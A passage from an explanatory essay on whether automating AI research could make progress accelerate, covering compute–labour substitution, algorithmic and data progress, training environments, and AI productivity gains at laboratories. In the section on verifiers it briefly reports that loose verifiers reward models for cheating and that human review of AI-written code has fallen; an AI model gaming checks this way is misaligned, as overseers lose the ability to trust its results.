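Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written s here. It is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimises its costs changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Labour and compute are substitutes if s is above one and complements if it is below one. Whitfill and Wu combine the two into research effort with a standard formula:

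effort = (wK^((s−1)/s) + (1−w)L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is labour, and w is the weight on compute. When s = 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w).

Suppose the weights are equal and labour grows 100-fold while the number of chips stays the same. If s is 2, effort rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If s is 1, it rises by a factor of 10. If s is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

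| Increase in labour | Effort if s = 2 | Effort if s = 1 | Effort if s = 0.83 | Effort if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1.98 |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550 | 100 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The 0.83 column matches a calculation in Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but a laboratory working 30 times as fast would still make a decade of progress in four months. Approaching that speed would take an enormous workforce, since 10,000 times as much labour gives only half the maximum speed-up.

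Whitfill and Wu then ask when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, once AI can replace human researchers completely. If s is above one, the condition is the familiar one that r exceeds one. If s is exactly one and the weights are equal, r has to exceed two, because each doubling of labour is worth only half a doubling of effort. (This applies to estimates of r that count computing power as part of effort. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed compute.)

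If s is below one, no ordinary value of r is high enough to sustain the acceleration, because effort approaches a ceiling while improvements keep getting harder to find. Progress could accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of people would make progress at an increasing rate. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. A value of s below one would therefore limit the acceleration to a growth spurt, whose maximum size would depend on the exact value.

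### What laboratories' spending reveals

To estimate s, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, pay from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that responds by doubling its compute per employee has an s of 1, and one that responds by increasing it sixfold has an s of about 2.6.

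The laboratories' behaviour was close to the second case. Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. AI researchers could then keep progress accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips, if r were high enough.

They also tried a second version of the model, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as a frontier training run. The relevant quantity is then research compute divided by the training compute of a frontier model. A laboratory with 100 units of research compute can run ten such experiments if a frontier model takes 10 units to train, but only one if it takes 100. In this version, the estimate of s was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra labour produces no extra progress without extra frontier experiments.

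The two answers come from the same data because the price of a computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If computations become ten times cheaper but frontier training runs become 100 times larger, for example, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. When compute is measured in computations, this shift suggests that it can replace staff, since laboratories bought more of it as it became cheaper. But frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, so measuring compute that way suggests that laboratories can't easily replace it with staff.

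The second version also weakens Eth and Davidson's reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. The laboratory will use the same algorithms to train a more capable frontier model on all its training chips, so a test at that scale will need as many chips as before.

Neither estimate is good enough to settle the question. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation lowered s from 2.58 to roughly zero, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. It drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and, with equal weights, would limit the increase in research effort to about 325-fold.

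The second estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Their checks gave values between −0.77 and 0.13, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because every check relies on much the same assumption.

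The estimates from both versions could be biased if researchers became better at using computers, since that could have raised both their pay and their compute per person. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers, which individual laboratories hardly influence. The new estimates, 2.77 and 0.13, were barely different.

The second version still allows one way around the bottleneck. Researchers often learn about large models from small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu represent this with a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant multiplier doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But if AI researchers could draw reliable conclusions about large models from ever smaller tests, the number of useful experiments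 would keep growing even with a fixed number of chips.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The history of language models gives some reason for doubt. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested on small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

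Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated from these results to estimate a gain of about 350-fold for the training budgets of 2023.

A better balance between model size and training data added a 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and the improvements that help equally at every scale added 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the figure that Tadepalli cited from this research. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on large budgets account for 88% of the total. At very small budgets, the decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over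 the same time.

Gains like these can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles each time training compute grows tenfold. A laboratory that increases its training compute tenfold every year will then measure a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every year, even if it never changes the design again. The measured progress will stop when the laboratory's computing power stops growing.

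The measured growth in efficiency depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each word. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those.

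*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate and of the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues used, had earlier looked for such an effect by fitting statistical models to the results of published language models. Some versions allowed algorithms to change how strongly performance responds to scale, and the estimated change was negligible. But newer models usually also had more compute, so the effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could separate them by varying one thing at a time, but their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their results for 2023 budgets depend on a long extrapolation. They also didn't test different datasets or anything invented after 2023.

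Even if they are right, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still make progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, points out that when algorithms depend on scale, they can improve ability much more at a large fixed computing budget than at a small one. If AI researchers at a laboratory with very large computers found another idea as important as the Transformer, they would get the larger gain at once.

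Some evidence also supports the reply from Cunningham and colleagues that laboratories favoured such ideas because their computing power kept growing. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which suggests that large gains are available at a fixed and fairly modest level of ability, at least when people look for them.

Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small tests, or even make small models worse. A laboratory short of compute might then discard them. It wouldn't have discarded the Transformer, which was already far ahead of the LSTM in the group's smaller tests. Nobody knows how many ideas researchers have wrongly rejected, because they rarely retry failed ideas at full scale.

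### Where the research compute goes

Laboratories' budgets show how much they value experiments, and OpenAI's 90% share was not unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated similar ratios for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both went public. The compute not used for final training runs goes to experiments, but also to generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release.

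According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they are behind the frontier and can copy what the leaders have discovered. This suggests that companies still have a lot of testing to do after they learn that an idea works.

The split also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's figures. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, enough for one-third of a frontier experiment. If it was nine times training compute, OpenAI could have run nine such experiments. The error wouldn't affect their estimate of s if the ratio stayed constant over the decade, but it would matter a great deal if the ratio rose from one-third to nine as laboratories grew. There is too little public information to tell which happened.

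Large experiment budgets also suggest that compute should get more than half the weight in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, 100 times as much labour would raise effort 16-fold if s is 2, 4.6-fold if s is 1, and at most 1.5-fold if s is 0.5. The first two gains are roughly half what equal weights would give, so a shortage of compute could slow research considerably even without imposing a hard limit.

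### How long the supply of chips can keep growing

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but that number is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. For chips made by Nvidia alone, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a doubling time of ten months.

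If labour and raw compute are complements, research effort can still grow about as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply more than tripled every year, research effort would grow quickly, but its growth rate wouldn't rise. If researchers need frontier-scale experiments, more chips help only when laboratories don't also use them to make frontier models larger. A laboratory that triples both its research compute and the size of its training runs can run no more frontier experiments than before. It would have to choose between a bigger model now and more research for later models.

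Growth in training compute could slow when training runs stop getting longer. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because it is better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but each run would then need more buildings and electricity.

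Data centres also face local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests, and $85 billion worth over three years.

Eventually money would run short as well. Spending that started at 1% of the world's economic output and doubled every year would exceed total output within seven years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem running out of GDP. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion. Growth at this rate relies on investors who expect much larger revenues later.

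### Using AI revenue to buy more chips

If AI brings in enough revenue, companies can spend it on more computing power and use that to build better models, which bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop already obvious at individual companies. The loop wouldn't count as self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, which requires computing power to be held fixed, but it could still make progress accelerate.

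Adding revenue makes their test easier to pass. If a company's investment grows in proportion to its revenue, the strengths of three loops add up:

- the research loop, which their calibration puts at 0.56
- a loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data
- a loop in which revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers

The two revenue loops would have to contribute 0.44 between them. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, the return to research is 1, and a 1% rise in effective compute improves models enough to raise revenue by x%. Leaving data aside, the loops contribute x and two-thirds of x, so x has to be more than about 0.26. This means that doubling effective compute would have to raise revenue by at least 20%.

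This doesn't look like a very high bar. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year and effective compute about tenfold, so x would be nearly 0.5 if better models were the only reason for the growth. But companies also found new customers for abilities their models already had, and bought more chips to serve them. The true figure must therefore be lower, though nobody has measured it. Investors supply most of the money laboratories spend, so for now the number of chips depends more on investors' expectations than on revenue from models.

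*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, AI does some of the work in every sector, including research on software and on chips. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

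*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column summarising the results, reports that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth and 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in ordinary production, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen more slowly for chips than in other fields. AI that designs better chips also directly relieves the shortage of computing power. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

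These results depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means that the work only people can do never limits output. If the elasticity were lower, adding more AI workers would help less and less, and growth would fade. They think such bottlenecks are important, but show that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy only just above the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades before its growth became dramatic. The 13% figure therefore shows that explosive growth is possible under favourable conditions, and is not a forecast of when it will start.

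Revenue loops are also slower than software loops. A laboratory can start using a better training method within days. To turn a better model into more chips, it has to sell the model, raise money, order chips from factories with limited capacity, and find a site with enough power. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5, lengthening the cycle from six months to two years cuts the fastest possible growth of a laboratory's lead from 125% a year to about 22%. Revenue could therefore keep AI progress accelerating for longer than software alone, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden jump.

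### Experiments that could measure substitution

Past spending can't show how well labour replaces compute, because laboratories' staff, chips and training runs all grew together. Whitfill and Wu therefore plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues want similar ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey that would ask research managers about doubling staff or compute, but doubling may be too small a change to tell them much. With equal weights, twice as much labour raises effort by 46% if s is 2, 41% if it is 1, and 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could predict progress accurately enough to tell these apart. The difference would be much clearer with a tenfold increase, which would raise effort to 4.3, 3.2 or 1.8 times its old level. Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be impractical, but a laboratory could give some teams ten times as many AI agents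 as others and the same number of chips for experiments. The result would apply only to the agents tested, because better ones might waste fewer experiments.

A trial like this would not show whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, the issue that makes Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would help. A laboratory could go further by limiting some teams to small experiments, allowing others larger ones, and then testing everyone's best ideas in a full-sized training run. If the ideas from small experiments did just as well, AI researchers could make much more progress with the chips they already have, but if those ideas did much worse, the pace of research would depend on how many large experiments the laboratory had the computing power to run.

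## Whether a shortage of data would stop it

Models also need data to learn from, which neither more chips nor better algorithms can supply. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency hide this need because they credit algorithms with nearly every improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that much of this improvement came from better data.

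Millidge's main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3, which have almost the same architecture and training set-up. Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Millidge admitted to having no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see whether the newer designs or the newer data help more.

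*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Based on the study's yearly figures, the two together reduced it only about 15-fold, compared with the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains were independent.

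The largest training runs used 10^19 computing operations, which is tiny for a language model. Clean data may matter less to large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text, and much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible. The choice of test also affected the result, because data scores better partly by resembling the test. One dataset full of patents, legal opinions and code did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

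If data supplied most of the past gains, faster research on algorithms alone would bring much smaller ones. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the separate gains in the experiment. If the split were the same at the frontier and data stopped improving, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.4, well below the threshold. Laboratories could limit the drop by moving their data researchers to algorithms, or avoid it if AI can improve the data too.

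### Better data or better use of data

An older result seems more reassuring. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that most efficiency gains act like a larger dataset rather than a larger model. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, data efficiency explained 16.8% of the improvement and parameter efficiency 2.1%, with the rest coming from scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck, since existing text lasts longer if algorithms learn more from each page.

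But a model can also learn more from a page because the page is better, and the 2024 study could not distinguish between the two explanations. If better pages were responsible, its result supports Millidge and gives little evidence of what happens when good pages run short. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has since called the split "pretty weak evidence", because small changes to the statistical fit can reverse it.

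Ho made that comment in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which describes better data as an important cause of recent gains and possibly the main one. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which seems too large to be explained by the differences between their designs. But Ho doubts that data can explain the whole gap, since some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data.

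### Filtered text and checked answers

Web text is the kind of data most likely to run out. The 2019 dataset in the Patel experiment, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, dataset builders were collecting pages from the whole web and training a classifier to predict which ones would improve a model. AI researchers could speed this up by testing many filters, but they would still be choosing from existing pages. If they filter too strictly, the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering is probably a one-time boost.

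Synthetic data don't have this limit, but a model that only imitates another model's answers is unlikely to surpass it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. This is a large gain in measured efficiency, but the better model had to exist first. A laboratory can get further by training only on the answers that pass a check.

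In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,477 successful attempts at scientific tasks by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and trained smaller Qwen models on them. The smallest improved from 26.5% to 33.3% on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 57.8% on the same test, so the weaker model was closing part of the gap with a stronger one. The experiment doesn't show that a frontier model can improve itself this way.

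### How to build a training environment

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt many times. *AutoGym* (2026) divides a training environment into a task, a simulated world in which to attempt it, and a verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on Airbnb for certain dates. The world would be a copy of Airbnb's website, and the verifier would compare the model's answer with the right one.

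Training tasks have to be the right difficulty for the model. The training method compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, heard that laboratories want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Laboratories may drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. As models improve, more of the existing tasks therefore become too easy to be useful for training.

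AI agents can already do most of the construction when they have working code to start from. Zhang and colleagues' system turned 7,110 public scientific code repositories into 97,659 environments:

1. A model suggests search terms, and the system selects repositories that contain data and have a published paper behind them.
2. A model rewrites each scientific analysis as a single program, and the system discards programs that don't run.
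3. The model turns the analysis into tasks, for example by removing a function or inserting an error.
4. The system runs the correct program to get the answer, then generates a verifier.
5. A second model, GPT-5.5, looks for faults and sends bad environments back for up to three rounds of repair.

The repair loop fixed 49.4% of the environments that failed the first inspection. Three researchers with PhDs then examined a sample of 600 and unanimously approved 95.5%. Buying this many tasks would cost roughly $20 million to $195 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, though the purchased tasks might be harder or more useful.

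Agents can also build environments for AI research. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes 555 machine learning tasks that a system generated and tested without human input. GPT-5 reliably improved on the starting solution in 31.5% of them and sometimes did so in another 33.3%. The second group is more useful for training because attempts at its tasks include both successes and failures. This is a direct form of recursive self-improvement, although success on short machine learning tasks may not carry over to the harder problems at a frontier laboratory.

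### Where agents still need people

Models are much less reliable at building environments without working code to copy. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, AI-generated web environments could be completed. Models trained in them learned little, because many of the failures were caused by faults in the websites.

Writing a verifier for a task is harder than solving the task, because the verifier has to recognise every valid solution. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing verifiers for 222 tasks. The verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For a credit card task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless look-up, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

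Most of the wrong rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from verifiers that rejected everything. A builder can catch such a verifier fairly easily with one solution known to be correct. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from the scientists' own code. A verifier that accepts bad work is more dangerous, because training then rewards the model for cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this as their main quality concern. People also build verifiers that accept bad work. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because its grader counted skipped tests as passed.

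Experts are most useful where no finished program contains the answer. They know what a good financial report looks like, which shortcuts would be unacceptable, and how people use the software. Barber and Denain say that experts are easier to find than to manage. Companies have to check the experts' work and make sure they aren't asking a language model to write the tasks.

AI companies have been willing to pay for this. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. That is still small beside the $19 billion or so that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026, so laboratories could afford much more data if they could get it. Suppliers were growing in 2026:

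- The data company micro1 planned to spend $1 billion in a year on other companies' records, as Constantin (2026) reported in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*. It wanted examples of "exceptions that require judgment".
- Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.
- Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, had only nine employees but annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures of dollars, its chief executive told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*.

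Halluminate's chief executive also estimates that its environments must become twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful. At seven months, that is about a 3.3-fold increase each year. If the expert time needed to build each environment grew in proportion, AI would have to make the experts 3.3 times as productive every year to keep the cost per environment steady. This is one company's estimate, and the company has an interest in persuading customers to keep buying, but the reasoning applies to any task that models learn to pass.

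### Why narrow ability could pull ahead

Checking is easiest where a computer can do it, as in mathematics and programming. Some environments can be built without people or language models. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates fictional worlds from rules, so each new question takes almost no effort to produce and has an exactly known answer.

Judgement is more expensive to check because experts may disagree, and long projects are expensive because each attempt takes longer. Suppose a model needs 64 attempts to produce one success. One machine can finish them in just over five hours if each takes five minutes, but it needs more than five years if each takes a month. A laboratory can run the attempts in parallel, but it still has to pay for 64 months of machine time and judge the results.

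Laboratories therefore have a reason to concentrate on what they can check. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found efficiency gains of 11-fold in mathematics and 7.5-fold on its main, more general test, and suggests that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

Cunningham and colleagues use a model with two kinds of ability to show where this could lead. Narrow ability helps to improve algorithms, while broad ability produces most of the economic value. Only narrow ability feeds back into research, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate without broad ability doing the same. For broad ability to accelerate as well,

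(strength of the feedback on efficiency) + (change in the response of broad ability to efficiency) > 1

The second term is the percentage by which this response changes when efficiency rises by 1%. It would be negative if a shortage of data made better algorithms less and less useful outside mathematics and code.

Suppose the feedback has a strength of 1.3 and the second term is −0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by 23%. But the two numbers add up to 0.8, so each doubling also lowers the growth rate of broad ability by 13%. AI would get better, at an increasing rate, at improving algorithms, while its progress in law or management slowed.

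The two abilities are harder to separate in practice. AI research includes quick tests of code, but also decisions about which expensive experiment to run, so a shortage of data on good judgement would weaken the research loop itself. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would reduce the need for expert data everywhere. Ho raises the possibility that better environments could drive an intelligence explosion on their own, since gains from data may depend less on ever larger training runs.

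### Results outside easily checked tasks

In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks from the investigation a buyer carries out before acquiring a company. Deal professionals wrote the tasks, basing them on real transactions. One task involved revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, while the terms kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. Models often left out required changes or relied on instructions that a later message had replaced.

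This fits the idea that broad ability lags, but a lack of easy checks may not be the reason. The seven frontier models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved only 18% to 25% of the full problems in SciCode, a scientific programming test that a computer can grade. Ability also rises unevenly within the easily checked fields. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

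A single low score also can't show whether progress is slow. Designing tests requires judgement, and METR's ratings of AI-designed tests rose within a year, so ability is improving outside easily checked work too. The best sign that easily checked work is improving faster is Epoch AI's earlier finding that the measures showing acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics. A more direct test would give successive models the same professional tasks, have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and compare the yearly gains with those in programming.

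## How much faster AI makes the people who build it

In 2026 every leading AI laboratory still relied on people for part of its research, so the strength of the feedback loop depended on how much faster AI made them. Writing more code improves the next model only if the code helps engineers get more useful work done, that work speeds up research, and the research produces a better model. Part of the gain can be lost at each step. In the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code as in 2024, but each person probably did two to three times as much work, and research probably moved less than twice as fast.

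### Code written

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic generators rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that AI wrote or helped write a similar share of OpenAI's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI.

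The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, AI writes 80% of the code but the total hasn't changed. Anthropic's figure for output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, averaged over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but it thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

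Programmers elsewhere lose most of such a gain before they release software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

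| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

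Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to the stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two have equal weight, doubling the code that arrives at a stage raises its output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The losses may be smaller in AI research. A researcher can learn from an experiment that runs once and never becomes a product, so the drop between projects and releases matters less. But research code has to be correct, and checking it takes people's time. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and most of the data come from public projects.

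A company can keep more of the gain if it accepts less human checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

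By comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold gain in output to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase in output came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%. Most of the 1.5-fold gain came with continued use, though this may partly be because productive people use AI more.

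Reviewers at the company each handled about twice as many pull requests as before and could not keep up. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but counting reversals misses subtle faults.

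Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck and now has Claude check proposed code changes before they are merged. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

### Work done per person

Kwa assumes that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time writing code before AI, and that AI doesn't speed up the other half of their work. In the simplest model, writing eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or 2.83.

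One might expect the answer to depend heavily on how well extra code can replace other work, such as planning and analysis. In Kwa's calculation it hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for eightfold output | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

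If extra code is of little use without more planning, researchers spend the time AI saves them on other work instead of coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If code is a good replacement for other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough for the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

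A weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. In early 2025, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when METR let them use AI. If Anthropic now writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose (Kwa's rough central figure), useful code has grown 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. The uplift could be as low as 1.84 if AI also speeds up routine code more than important code.

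People may also write code they would never have bothered with before. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a web page for watching long-running agents. But if AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, on projects they would have worked on anyway, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, a figure also included in the model's system card (its published safety and testing report). Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

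The main reason to discount such answers is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

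The slowdown is now out of date. It applied to programmers who knew their projects well and used the models of early 2025, and some of them had little experience with AI tools. Their mistaken belief about how much AI sped them up is more relevant to 2026, since better models don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. But some of the error probably came from inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

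METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

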